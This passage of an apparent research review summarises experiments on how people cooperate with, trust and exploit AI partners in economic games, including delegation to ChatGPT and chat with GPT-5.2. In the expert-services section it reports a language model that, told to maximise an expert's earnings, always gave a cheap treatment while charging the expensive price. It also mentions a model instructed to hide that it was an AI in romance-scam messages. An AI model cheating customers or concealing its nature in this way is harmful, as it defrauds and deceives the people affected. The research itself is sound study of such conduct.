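A laboratory experiment in Spain seems to contradict the result for the prisoner's dilemma. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play one-shot and repeated versions of the game with other people or with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. In the one-shot games, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with another person. In the repeated games, they cooperated less with the agent. They were also more likely to exploit it.

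The disagreement about one-shot games may be less serious than it looks. If the true rates of cooperation are 49% with humans and 36% with an AI, an experiment with 100 people in each group, the size that Karpus and colleagues used, would produce a significant two-tailed difference only about half the time. One experiment could easily show the effect while another did not. The agents also differed in a way that should matter, because the Spanish participants knew that theirs represented a person, whereas most of the American participants read nothing about who would benefit from the AI's points.

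The gap is harder to explain in repeated games. Exploiting a partner may require some confidence that the partner will cooperate. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, participants have to guess, but after several rounds they may have seen the partner cooperate repeatedly. The American results fit this idea, since the gap was 13 points when participants had to guess and 41 points when second players in the trust game already knew. The idea also fits the finding by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in the previous section, that the label made no clear difference until the partner had made a move.

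In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (2024), Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues had a much larger sample of 1,847 people each play ten repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each one. They told everyone truthfully what kind of partner they had. Some played with people. Others played with an "imitator", an algorithm that copied the recorded choices of a randomly selected human player in similar situations. A third group played with an "optimizer", which had learned to maximize its own earnings against the imitator. Because the imitator played much as people did, comparing it with human partners comes close to isolating the effect of knowing that the partner is a machine.

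After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Cooperation becomes more attractive as this probability rises, because there is more future cooperation to lose. Blonski and colleagues used a threshold from game theory that also takes account of the risk of cooperating alone:

threshold = (*g* + *l*) ÷ (1 + *g* + *l*)

*g* is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and *l* is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are divided by how much more a player earns when both cooperate than when both defect. In their game, *g* was 0.6 and *l* was 0.8, so the threshold was 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or about 58%. The table shows the share of participants who cooperated in the first round of a game, excluding the first three of the ten games.

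| Chance of another round | Human partner | Imitator | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 55% | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 85% | 77% | 65% | 57% |

People cooperated less with the imitator than with humans in all three versions, by 11 to 23 percentage points. These figures are for opening moves, so the gap does not depend on anything earlier in the same game, but it does partly depend on experience from previous games. In the first game, more than half of participants opened by cooperating, whichever type of partner they had, and the differences grew as they played more games. For the imitator, the evidence of this growth is borderline (p = 0.06). An experiment that lets people play only one game may therefore measure the effect while it is still small.

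In the version of the game with an 85% chance of another round, the optimizer always opened with cooperation, yet people cooperated with it less often than with other humans, who were less dependable. They averaged 87 points per round against it, while it averaged 56. Steady mutual cooperation would have given each player 90, so participants left the algorithm much worse off without gaining anything themselves.

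When the chance of another round was below the threshold, the optimizer never opened with cooperation, and people soon stopped cooperating with it. They had found out that the algorithm was selfish and responded sensibly, so this part of the result has little to do with people exploiting machines. Distrust can clearly reduce cooperation with a selfish machine, but it does not explain why people take advantage of a cooperative one.

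### What people expect from language models

Most of these experiments described the partner as an unfamiliar AI or algorithm. People now have experience with chatbots, and may have more definite expectations when they play a game with one. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) looked for such expectations in a guessing game with 72 students in April 2024.

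Three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a good guess would be around 33. But if the others work that out too, a better guess is about 22, and so on down to 0, the choice that game theory predicts for perfectly rational players. A low number suggests that a player expects the others to reason carefully.

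The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The share who picked 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who picked 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four said they expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and splitting the prize.

The versions of both models that the researchers used (GPT-3.5 and Claude 2) picked 50. The students had overestimated the models, but this didn't hurt their results, since any number below 50 would have won.

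The main weakness of the experiment is that everyone played against humans first. The students may have picked lower numbers later because they had had more time to think about the game. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against humans was the first task. Without that session, the difference in average choices shrinks from 6 points to about 4 and is no longer significant (p = 0.15). The evidence for an increase in zeros is slightly stronger, at 17% against 6% (p = 0.07). The evidence about cooperation consists of four students' explanations. Newer models may also have changed what people expect.

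If people do expect language models to be both clever and cooperative, this should increase cooperation in the stag hunt, but in chicken or the trust game it could lead people to exploit them. Karpus and colleagues warn of this risk when they discuss policies that promise AI will always be benevolent. People who believe the promise may feel free to push in front of a self-driving car because they are sure it will stop.

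### Does the missing victim explain it?

People may exploit machines more readily because they think nobody loses anything. Von Schenk and colleagues tested this by varying what happened to the machine's earnings. Each of the 899 participants made 30 choices between a selfish and a more generous division of money, either as dictators or as second players responding to a partner's move. One group had a human partner. The other groups had a machine partner, and the researchers either told them who received the machine's money or did not mention it.

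| Partner and recipient of its earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| Human | 30% |
| Machine, another participant receives the money | 24% |
| Machine, its programmer receives the money | 24% |
| Machine, no information | 14% |
| Machine, the machine keeps the money | 13% |
| Machine, nobody receives the money | 9% |

Telling people that another participant would receive the machine's earnings closed nearly two thirds of the gap between machine and human partners, compared with saying nothing about the money. That is a large effect for one line of the instructions, and it matters for interpreting earlier studies. Of the 160 earlier studies whose instructions von Schenk and colleagues classified, 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings, and only nine gave the earnings to a person.

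The researchers also estimated how much weight participants gave to their partner's earnings. When the participant is ahead, a simplified version of their model is

satisfaction = (1 − β) × own earnings + β × partner's earnings

so someone is willing to give up β ÷ (1 − β) pounds to increase the partner's earnings by one pound. With human partners, β was 0.35, which makes that amount about 53 pence. With a machine that earned money for a person, it was about 31 pence. With a machine that earned for nobody, or whose earnings the instructions did not mention, β was close to zero.

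Reciprocity followed the same pattern. Participants gave more weight to the earnings of a human who had treated them kindly, and they did the same for a machine if a person received its money. Otherwise, the machine's kindness made no difference. Karpus and colleagues suggested in 2021 that people repay a human's cooperation because they see it as a sacrifice, made after weighing selfish against shared interests, whereas a machine only does what its programmers or training made it do. If this were the main reason people reciprocate less with machines, it shouldn't matter who receives the money, because the program chooses the same way in both cases. But a human recipient restored reciprocity, which suggests that it matters more whether a person stands to lose money.

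Von Schenk and colleagues classify 55% of participants as "spiteful" when nobody received the machine's earnings, compared with 11% when the partner was human. Most people in these conditions are better described as indifferent than spiteful. The category comes from a statistical model that sorts people into three types, and only a small fraction of people gave up their own money to reduce the machine's earnings. The result therefore need not conflict with the stag hunt, where few people paid to beat the AI.

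When people aren't told where a machine's money goes, they may assume whatever suits them. Of the participants who played without this information, 42% said the machine's money was not paid out to anyone. Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play, and only 18% of them thought so. The non-players were much more likely to think that the experimenter kept the money (21% against 4% of players). The researchers conclude that players believed what made selfishness easier to justify. However, they asked about these beliefs after the game, so some players may have found the justification only after acting. Different assistants also categorized the two groups' answers, which could account for some of the difference.

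The gap did not close completely when the machine was earning for another participant. People were still 6 percentage points less generous to it than to a human partner, although a person would get the money in both cases. Perhaps the machine in between makes that person seem more distant. Other experiments found similar behavior. The Spanish participants exploited an agent that acted for a human, and the American ones exploited an AI that earned money for an institution. Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that people also respond with less trust and cooperation when a language model makes decisions for another person. However, people may care less about an institution's budget than about another participant's bonus.

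### Guilt after exploitation

If people feel that a machine can't be a victim, exploiting one should not make them feel guilty. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had already made this claim in the title of their 2016 paper, *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. In the Reciprocity game, participants who took all four stars from an AI reported feeling significantly less guilty about the outcome than those who took them from a person (p = 0.0003, two-tailed). Of all the emotions that Karpus and colleagues measured, guilt differed most clearly between the two kinds of partner.

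People reported little guilt even after exploiting a human. In the American trust game and prisoner's dilemma combined, guilt ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 averaged 1.5 among people who had exploited a human and 0.7 among those who had exploited an AI.

These averages leave out everyone who cooperated, who may have done so to avoid feeling guilty. That probably makes the difference look smaller than it is. Only a quarter of second players in the trust game exploited a human, and they were presumably the people least troubled by guilt. Two thirds exploited the AI, so that group must have included many people who would have shared with a human. Yet on average they felt less guilty than those who exploited a human. This fits the view that expected guilt restrains people from exploiting humans but not machines, though it doesn't prove it, because people reported their feelings only after choosing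 and seeing the result.

Schniter and colleagues found that people playing trust games invested similarly in humans and robots. Their social emotions differed between the two kinds of partner, depending partly on whether the outcome affected another person, but their other emotions did not.

### Japan and the United States

The lack of a victim can't fully explain why people cooperate less with a machine if people in different countries respond differently to the same victimless game. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, translated the instructions of the American trust game and prisoner's dilemma into Japanese and recruited 600 online workers in Japan in the summer of 2021. They compared the results with the American data from the original experiments. In both countries, the AI's points benefited nobody, and the instructions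 did not suggest otherwise.

The first percentage in each cell is again for human partners and the second for AI partners.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player cooperated | 74%, 78% | 68%, 79% |
| Trust game, second player cooperated | 75%, 34% | 66%, 56% |
| Trust game, second player expected cooperation | 79%, 83% | 82%, 70% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | 49%, 36% | 41%, 42% |
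| Prisoner's dilemma, expected cooperation | 59%, 52% | 48%, 45% |

Japanese second players expected less from the AI than American ones did, but treated it much better when it cooperated. In the trust game, the odds that a second player shared were 0.17 times as high with an AI as with a human in the United States, and 0.65 times as high in Japan. The ratio of these figures is 3.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 10.6), so the difference between the countries is unlikely to be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding ratio among people who expected cooperation is 1.8 (0.5 to 5.9), which is too imprecise to show whether the countries differ.

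Exploitation of AI appears to be weaker in Japan than in the United States, but Karpus and colleagues go beyond their data when they describe it as absent in Japan. Across both games, 69% of the Japanese participants who had an opportunity to exploit a human cooperated, compared with 61% of those who could exploit an AI. These participants were second players in the trust game and players in the prisoner's dilemma who expected cooperation. The difference is not significant, but the experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

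The emotional difference was larger. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 among Americans. They were also angrier, more disappointed and less happy about the outcome than the Americans were. The Japanese participants felt about the same whether they had exploited a human or an AI. National habits in answering such questions probably don't explain the difference, because after mutual cooperation the Japanese participants used the extreme ends of the scale as readily as the Americans. However, the evidence that the guilt gap between human and AI partners differs by country is modest. The difference is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.031) but not after adjusting for age, gender and other characteristics (p = 0.072).

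Guilt may therefore be one reason why Japanese participants exploited the AI less, though the researchers measured it only among those who did exploit it and did not test where it came from. In other research, people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel emotions such as fear and pain, and more willing to show them moral concern. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that Japanese participants may care more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or may more readily imagine a person who benefits from the machine's success. Telling players in both countries who receives the AI's earnings would help test the last idea.

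## Disclosed, hidden and uncertain use of a language model

In nearly all the experiments so far, participants read either that their partner was a human or that it was a machine. Outside the laboratory, people often don't get this information. A landlord who receives a polite counter-offer by email may not know whether the tenant wrote it or asked ChatGPT to. People can know they are dealing with a machine, believe they are dealing with a human, or be unsure which it is.

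Telling people that their partner is human does not guarantee that they believe it. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), 1,395 people in the UK competed in an online auction. Every statement that participants read was true, and afterwards they could earn a small bonus by guessing what kind of opponent they had faced. Of those told that their opponent was certainly human, 61% guessed that it was an AI. They guessed after 30 rounds of bidding, so they may have believed the label at first.

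### ChatGPT decides for someone else

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied what happens when people know that a language model is involved and when they can't tell. ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of real participants, who received the resulting payoffs. The abstract reports a sample of 3,552 people, the sum of 2,905 players and 647 raters who tried to recognise ChatGPT's decisions. The methods section reports slightly more of each (2,947 and 655).

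The players took part in five one-shot games. Four were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the trust game and the ultimatum game. The fifth was a coordination game, in which two players each pick one of five planets and earn 5 points each if they pick the same one, but only 2 if they don't. Since the trust and ultimatum games have two roles, there were seven different decisions to make. In every pair, one player had AI support and the other did not, and everyone made decisions in both positions. The experiment had three versions:

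- In the random version, there was a 50% chance that ChatGPT would decide for the supported player.
- In the open version, supported players chose whether to delegate each decision to ChatGPT, and their partners could take this into account.
- In the hidden version, supported players could also delegate, but their partners did not find out.

In the random and open versions, unsupported players gave two answers, one in case the other person decided and one in case ChatGPT did. In the hidden version, they gave a single answer that applied in both cases. Asking for two answers side by side shows how the same person treats a human and ChatGPT, and it needs no false labels. But it also draws attention to the difference, so people may distinguish between the two more than they otherwise would.

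Between games, players learned nothing about anyone's choices, so they had to decide how to treat ChatGPT based on what they already thought of it rather than how it played. The researchers had collected ChatGPT's decisions in advance from a January 2023 version, giving it the same instructions as the players and telling it to pretend to be a person.

### More distrust and less exploitation

The table combines the random and open versions. In this trust game, the first player could send 2 points, which the researchers tripled, and the second player could return any part of the resulting 6 points.

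| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player sent the points | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game, points returned by second player | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt, cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game, chose Earth (the most popular planet) | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game, points offered out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
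| Ultimatum game, lowest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All seven differences are statistically significant, although the last is tiny. The trust game results are almost the reverse of those from Karpus and colleagues, whose participants trusted an AI but exploited it. Here, first players were clearly less trusting of ChatGPT, but second players returned only 8% less when it had decided to trust them.

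The weaker exploitation makes sense because a real person received ChatGPT's points. The greater distrust is harder to explain. These participants knew the machine was ChatGPT, and the side-by-side questions may have encouraged them to treat it differently. They also rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). Dvorak and colleagues consider a general lack of trust the most natural explanation for their results, though they say they can't identify the mechanism.

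The distrust was justified in some games but not in others. In the trust game, ChatGPT often trusted its partner but returned little when its partner trusted it, so first players had good reason to be wary. In the stag hunt, it always cooperated. The 30% of players who defected against it earned 5 points and left the person it represented with 1, when both could have had 8.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), estimated how much these reactions reduce payoffs. The average payoff would be 5.06 points if everyone played as they did towards humans, and 4.74 points, or about 6% less, if everyone played as they did towards ChatGPT. The loss ranged from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

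The 6% loss reflects only people's reactions, because the calculation left out ChatGPT's own decisions. The published paper includes those decisions and does not report the 6% figure. With them included, average payoffs rose in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game, because ChatGPT cooperated more and made more generous offers than people did. Payoffs fell in the coordination game, where it rarely chose Earth. In the trust game, second players gained, while first players lost only in the random version.

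Personalising the model did not help. In half the groups, players answered seven either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred truth or harmony, and ChatGPT then made decisions in the role of a person with those preferences. Players thought a personalised ChatGPT represented the other person somewhat better (1.94 against 1.54 on a scale from 0 to 4), but they treated it no better. Prior use of ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the loss either. Almost half the players had used it at least once, but that could mean anything from one brief try to daily use.

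People may also apply different norms to a model that acts for someone. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US how socially appropriate various decisions were. They paid participants for matching the most common answer, which gives people a reason to report the norm they think others share. Participants rated divisions of money as less appropriate when a language model made them on a person's behalf, and rated rejecting an offer as more appropriate when it came from a model. But they did not rate rejections as less appropriate when a model made them. These norms may have had little influence on the players in the ultimatum game, who raised their lowest acceptable offer by 0.05 points for ChatGPT.

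A person who openly delegates can lose money because of these reactions. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the US bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. All the players were human, but some appeared to the others as AI. In mixed groups, the supposed AIs earned about 18% less. The gap was 16 pence per round when the instructions described the AI as independent, and 15 pence when they described it as acting for a human. Given the uncertainty in this comparison, acting for a human could have halved the gap. A reduction of nearly two thirds is hard to reconcile with these results, though von Schenk and colleagues found one that large when they told people that another participant would receive the machine's money.

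### When people don't know

Dvorak and colleagues expected people in the hidden version of their experiment to treat an unknown partner worse than a known human. To test this, they scored each of the seven decisions and averaged the scores into an index. For example, cooperating scores 1 and defecting 0, and an offer of 4 points scores 0.8 because an equal split is 5. A higher index means that people made choices that tend to raise payoffs.

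In the open version without personalisation, the index was 0.71 for decisions towards humans and 0.63 for decisions towards ChatGPT. In the hidden version, supported players delegated 41% of their decisions. If their partners had averaged their two responses accordingly, the index would have been

0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63 ≈ 0.68

It was actually 0.71, the same as for known humans. The difference of 0.03 is roughly three standard errors, allowing for rounding in the published figures, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When asked afterwards, people said they expected others to delegate, so they had not overlooked the possibility.

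The 2024 version of the paper gives figures for each decision, and its percentages for known partners are within one point of the published ones. In the table below, the first column of numbers shows how often people in the partner's role secretly delegated. The next column shows the result if players had averaged their responses to humans and ChatGPT, weighted by that rate. The table omits the lowest acceptable offer, which hardly varied.

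| Decision | Partners who delegated | Expected from averaging | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player sent the points | 49% | 68% | 72% |
| Trust game, points returned | 55% | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | 36% | 54% | 57% |
| Stag hunt, cooperated | 29% | 75% | 75% |
| Coordination game, chose Earth | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Ultimatum game, points offered | 41% | 4.70 | 4.69 |

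People treated unknown partners much like humans when deciding whether to trust them, whether to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and which planet to choose. In the stag hunt and in ultimatum offers, the results match an average of how people treated humans and language models. The overall figure of 0.71 does not show this difference.

Dvorak and colleagues suggest that when people are unsure, they are lenient and act as if they were dealing with a human. They may do this out of habit, or to avoid the risk of mistreating someone who made their own decision. But leniency can't explain the results of the coordination game, where choosing Earth is no kinder than choosing Mars.

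Another possibility is that people were making sensible choices. Someone who has to choose between two options can't average them. Suppose a player in the stag hunt thinks that 80% of humans cooperate but only 40% of ChatGPT's decisions are cooperative. The threshold for cooperating is again 50%, so this player should cooperate with a known human and defect against ChatGPT. If 41% of partners delegate, an unknown partner is about 64% likely to cooperate (0.59 × 80% + 0.41 × 40%), so the player should still cooperate. An ultimatum offer, by contrast, can be a little lower when the partner might be a machine, and the offers match the averaging prediction. The points that second players returned fit less well, because they are about halfway between the averaging prediction and the amount returned to known humans.

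These explanations imply different outcomes as delegation becomes more common. If people are lenient by habit, they may go on treating unknown partners as human, whereas if they are weighing the odds, many could change their behaviour once machines become likely enough. The player in the example would start to defect when more than 75% of partners delegated. An experiment could test this by telling people different probabilities that their partner is a machine.

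The way the researchers asked the questions may also have contributed. People in the hidden version gave only one answer, and nothing prompted them to treat ChatGPT differently. Those in the other versions answered for a human and for ChatGPT side by side, which may have exaggerated the gap between 0.71 and 0.63.

Ferraz and Houf's auction experiment provides some evidence from a competitive setting. Two players bid for a prize of 100 points. Both paid their own final bid, but only the higher bidder won the prize, so both could easily lose money by raising the price. Some participants read what type of opponent they had, and others read that their opponent was equally likely to be either of two types. With the actual opponent held constant, reading that the opponent was or might be human raised the typical price by 6.7 points. Mentioning "an AI" without further description had no detectable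 effect, but mentioning an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered the price by 8.8 points.

The possibility of a human opponent may therefore be enough to make people compete as they would against a human. The evidence is limited because the analysis assumes that a possible human has the same effect as a certain one. The researchers also ran each description in a separate session, so other differences between the sessions could have affected the results.

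### Who delegates in secret, and who notices

If people expect to be treated worse when they use a language model openly, they should delegate more when nobody can see it. Dvorak and colleagues found a small difference in this direction, with players delegating 38% of decisions in the open version and 41% in the hidden one (p = 0.010). Players also rated hidden delegation as slightly more appropriate than open delegation. It is perhaps more surprising that they delegated so often in the open version, given how partners responded. Players who delegated did not have to write a short justification of their choice, which may have made delegating more attractive.

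The raters saw pairs of decisions, one made by ChatGPT and one by a human, and could earn a bonus for picking out ChatGPT's. From the decisions alone, they did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma (56% correct), where ChatGPT always cooperated. In the coordination game, they were right 36% of the time, perhaps because they expected a machine to pick the most obvious planet, which ChatGPT rarely did.

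Written justifications made the task easier. According to the 2024 paper, raters who saw them were right 57% to 73% of the time, except in the coordination game (45%). ChatGPT's justifications were usually more technical and often mentioned expected payoffs. The researchers had corrected the spelling and grammar of the human justifications and left out statements that gave the writer away, so raters had fewer clues than they might have had in real messages. But raters had an advantage over the recipient of an ordinary email, because they knew that exactly one decision in each pair was ChatGPT's.

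People can be much better at recognizing a language model when they know that one is involved. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of online romance scams, 22 people exchanged messages with a human and with a language model instructed never to reveal what it was. Some had doubts about the model, often because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was human. When the researchers told them that one partner was a language model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. The sample is very small, but it suggests that people can notice signs of a machine without concluding that they are talking to one.

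Hidden use can also harm people who don't use a language model at all. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, by Niszczota and Grützner (2026), workers earned bonuses for counting symbols in pictures, some with a model's help. 491 people in the UK could then spend their own money to reduce those bonuses. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had relied on the model for every task. Workers who said they hadn't used the model lost more than workers whom the researchers had observed not using it, presumably because participants suspected some of the first group of lying. Unknown partners in the games did not face this suspicion, probably in part because they made no claim that anyone could doubt.

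### Expert services

Disclosure could matter even more when customers can't judge what they are buying. Someone who takes a rattling car to a garage may not know whether it needs an expensive repair, or even whether the garage did the repair. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied an artificial market of this kind, in which consumers in groups of four could each approach one of four experts.

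Each consumer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and earned 10 points minus the price if the expert solved it. Otherwise they still paid the price. Experts could provide an expensive treatment that solved both kinds of problem or a cheap one that solved only small problems. Consumers knew the prices but not which treatment they needed, and could stay out of the market and keep 1.6 points.

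Without any safeguards, 66% of consumers approached an expert when the experts were human, and 44% to 50% did when the experts were a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The consumers knew that the model was earning money for a person. When experts had to solve the problem, the gap disappeared, with 77% to 78% of consumers approaching either kind. This suggests that consumers avoided the model because they feared it would cheat them.

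The consumers were right to be afraid. Erlei had told the model to maximise the expert's earnings, and without safeguards it always provided the cheap treatment and charged the price of the expensive one. In the version that had learned only from the instructions, that price was 5 points. Since the cheap treatment worked half the time, consumers who approached this model could expect 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0 points, less than the 1.6 they would have kept by staying out. Most human experts were honest. The models' prices also differed from the humans', so the difference in approach rates is not purely an effect of the label, but it shows that distrust of a machine can protect people.

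In a further experiment with 610 consumers, human experts could delegate their prices and treatments to the model. Consumers always saw which experts had delegated, and Erlei varied whether they also saw the model's goal. In some markets, the goal was always to maximise the expert's earnings. In others, the experts chose the goal, and could tell the model to maximise the combined earnings of expert and consumer or to treat both fairly. The table shows how many consumers approached an expert when there were no safeguards.

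| | Goal disclosed | Goal hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chose the model's goal | 80% | 66% |
| Model always maximised the expert's earnings | 56% | 70% |

Disclosure increased trade when experts could choose a goal that took account of the consumer. The share of consumers who picked a selfish model fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who picked one that maximised combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%. Consumers earned 2.9 points on average instead of 1.7, and experts earned about the same as before.

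When the model was always selfish, disclosing its goal led fewer people to approach an expert and reduced trade. It also raised consumers' average earnings from 1.2 points to 2.1 and lowered experts' from 1.9 to 1.1. A higher rate of trust or trade therefore doesn't always mean that consumers are better off.

Consumers could rely on these disclosures because the experimenter guaranteed they were true. A real seller with a selfish model would have an incentive to call it fair, and Erlei expects consumers to dismiss such claims unless regulators enforce them. Requiring experts to solve the problem was a more direct remedy. Under that rule, 76% of consumers approached an expert when they knew the model was selfish and 79% when its goal was hidden, not a significant difference.

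## When the declared machine can talk

Most of the machines described so far only pick options, so people have to guess what they will do next. A chatbot can announce a plan, ask its partner to cooperate and answer objections. Talking is one of the most effective ways to raise cooperation between people, but it may work less well when people know they are talking to a machine.

### What talk does between people

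Players who can talk can agree on a plan, make promises they would feel bad about breaking, and repair the relationship after someone defects. The rules of the game affect which of these matters most. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more even if the partner keeps their word, so an agreement only works if people feel bound by it.

In a repeated game, keeping an agreement can be in both players' selfish interest. In the game that Anwar and Georgalos used, each player earned 30 points per round for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 37 and the partner nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Suppose both players choose between always defecting and a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for the rest of the game.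 The participant can expect these total points:

| Participant's strategy | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

If *p* is the probability that the partner uses grim trigger, the participant should use it too when 150*p* + 68(1 − *p*) is larger than 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above about 27%. A believable message could raise *p* past that point, and then even a participant who doesn't care about the partner would expect to earn more by using grim trigger. Agreeing on a plan should therefore work with a known machine even if people have no qualms about exploiting one, but a promise that rests only on conscience may not work.

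In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) had people play the Block Dilemma face to face, with the chance to talk. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. Players earn the value of their blocks if all three have the same colour, the same shape or nothing in common. Otherwise they lose a quarter of that value. The best fair plan is to take turns collecting the valuable squares while the other player collects the triangles. This is risky, because a player who gives up the squares in one round may not get them in the next. A safer plan gives both players a decent set in every round, but earns less.

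Twenty pairs played 15 rounds each. None of the ten silent pairs took turns with the squares, and most settled on the safer plan. Many of the pairs who could talk did take turns, and they earned $1.08 per person per round, compared with $0.67 for the silent pairs. Talking helped them find the better plan, check that the other player had understood it, and decide who would go first. It also helped one pair recover after they had discussed taking turns but one player kept the squares for three more rounds. The other player raised the idea of retaliating, retaliated in round 6, and got the squares in round 7, and they took turns from then on.

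### A robot that announces its plans

Whiting and colleagues then had 45 people play the same game with a robot called Tibor, which had a mechanical arm and a face on a screen. The robot ran S#, a version of the S++ algorithm that can also talk. S# announces the strategy it is following and uses its partner's proposals to help choose a strategy. Participants could propose plans by speaking phrases from a list, even in conditions where the robot did not reply.

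When the robot gave no signals, people cooperated with it in about a quarter of rounds. The rate was more than twice as high in every other condition. People earned $0.76 per round in the conditions where the robot stated its strategy, compared with $0.46 where it did not. What the robot said seems to have helped people act on proposals. Of the 28 people who discussed taking turns with a robot that gave signals, 23 did so, compared with three of the eight who discussed it with a robot that gave none.

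Facial expressions and remarks about feelings also raised cooperation, even when the robot did not state its strategy. In 12 of the 22 games in which the robot could state its strategy, it made the unfair proposal that it should always get the squares. Across all conditions, it earned $0.90 per round, while its human partners earned $0.61.

The silent robot's poor results could have come from people's attitude to robots or from the way it played. To find out, Whiting and colleagues had a human assistant play against ten more people, secretly picking the blocks that the algorithm chose. Neither player could talk. The disguised algorithm did about as badly as the silent robot, and there was significantly more fighting than between two ordinary human players (p = 0.014). S# tries the safer plan that silent people prefer only after its aspiration level has fallen. The researchers conclude that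 this mismatch was the main problem, but with so few participants they could not rule out that the label also had an effect.

### Agreeing on a plan with GPT-5.2

The robot's partners had to choose from a list of phrases, but participants in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment could write whatever they liked to GPT-5.2, which they knew was an AI. Each participant played seven repeated games, and the model had no memory of earlier games.

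| Partner and chat | Participants | Cooperated | Games in which cooperation broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 72 | 84% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 32% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | – |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and most of this increase was already present in the first round of each game. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating, with or without chat, so the change came from the participants. The groups that chatted with it were in Lancaster and the group without chat was in Birmingham, but differences between British students in the two cities are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

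The comparison with human partners is less reliable. That group was also in Birmingham, and its members had 40 seconds to chat before each round, while those who chatted with GPT-5.2 had 120 seconds to allow for the model's delays. GPT-5.2's advantage over a human partner was 8 points overall, but it shrank to 3 points in the last three games and was no longer significant. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether talking helps as much with a machine as with a person.

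GPT-5.2 did most of the planning. Before the first round, 98% of its contributions stated a rule for the whole game, compared with only 21% of participants' contributions. Its usual rule was to cooperate as long as the partner did and to punish defection. Pairs of humans hardly discussed rules, and half of their contributions were two words or fewer.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that talking with the AI works mainly by leading both players to expect cooperation. The calculation above shows why that could be enough. That explanation also fits the finding that one conversation had as much effect as many. But nearly all of GPT-5.2's contributions also contained a promise, so the experiment can't show whether people were following a sensible plan or felt obliged to return a commitment.

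The researchers also estimated which strategies people used by finding the mix that best fitted their choices while allowing for mistakes. The table leaves out two less common strategies.

| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
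| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |

The clearest result is that constant defection almost disappeared once people could talk. The researchers also suggest that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. That is harder to establish, because always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger produce the same moves until someone defects, and only about 16% of rounds in the games with AI chat came after a defection. The difference in tit-for-tat is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the difference in unconditional cooperation is not quite significant (p = 0.062).

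### Little to repair

Chatting before every round instead of once added less than one point to cooperation with GPT-5.2. It added about 11 points in an earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, in which people played each other with the same payoffs. But in that experiment, each choice had a 10% chance of registering as the opposite one, so pairs had more misunderstandings to clear up.

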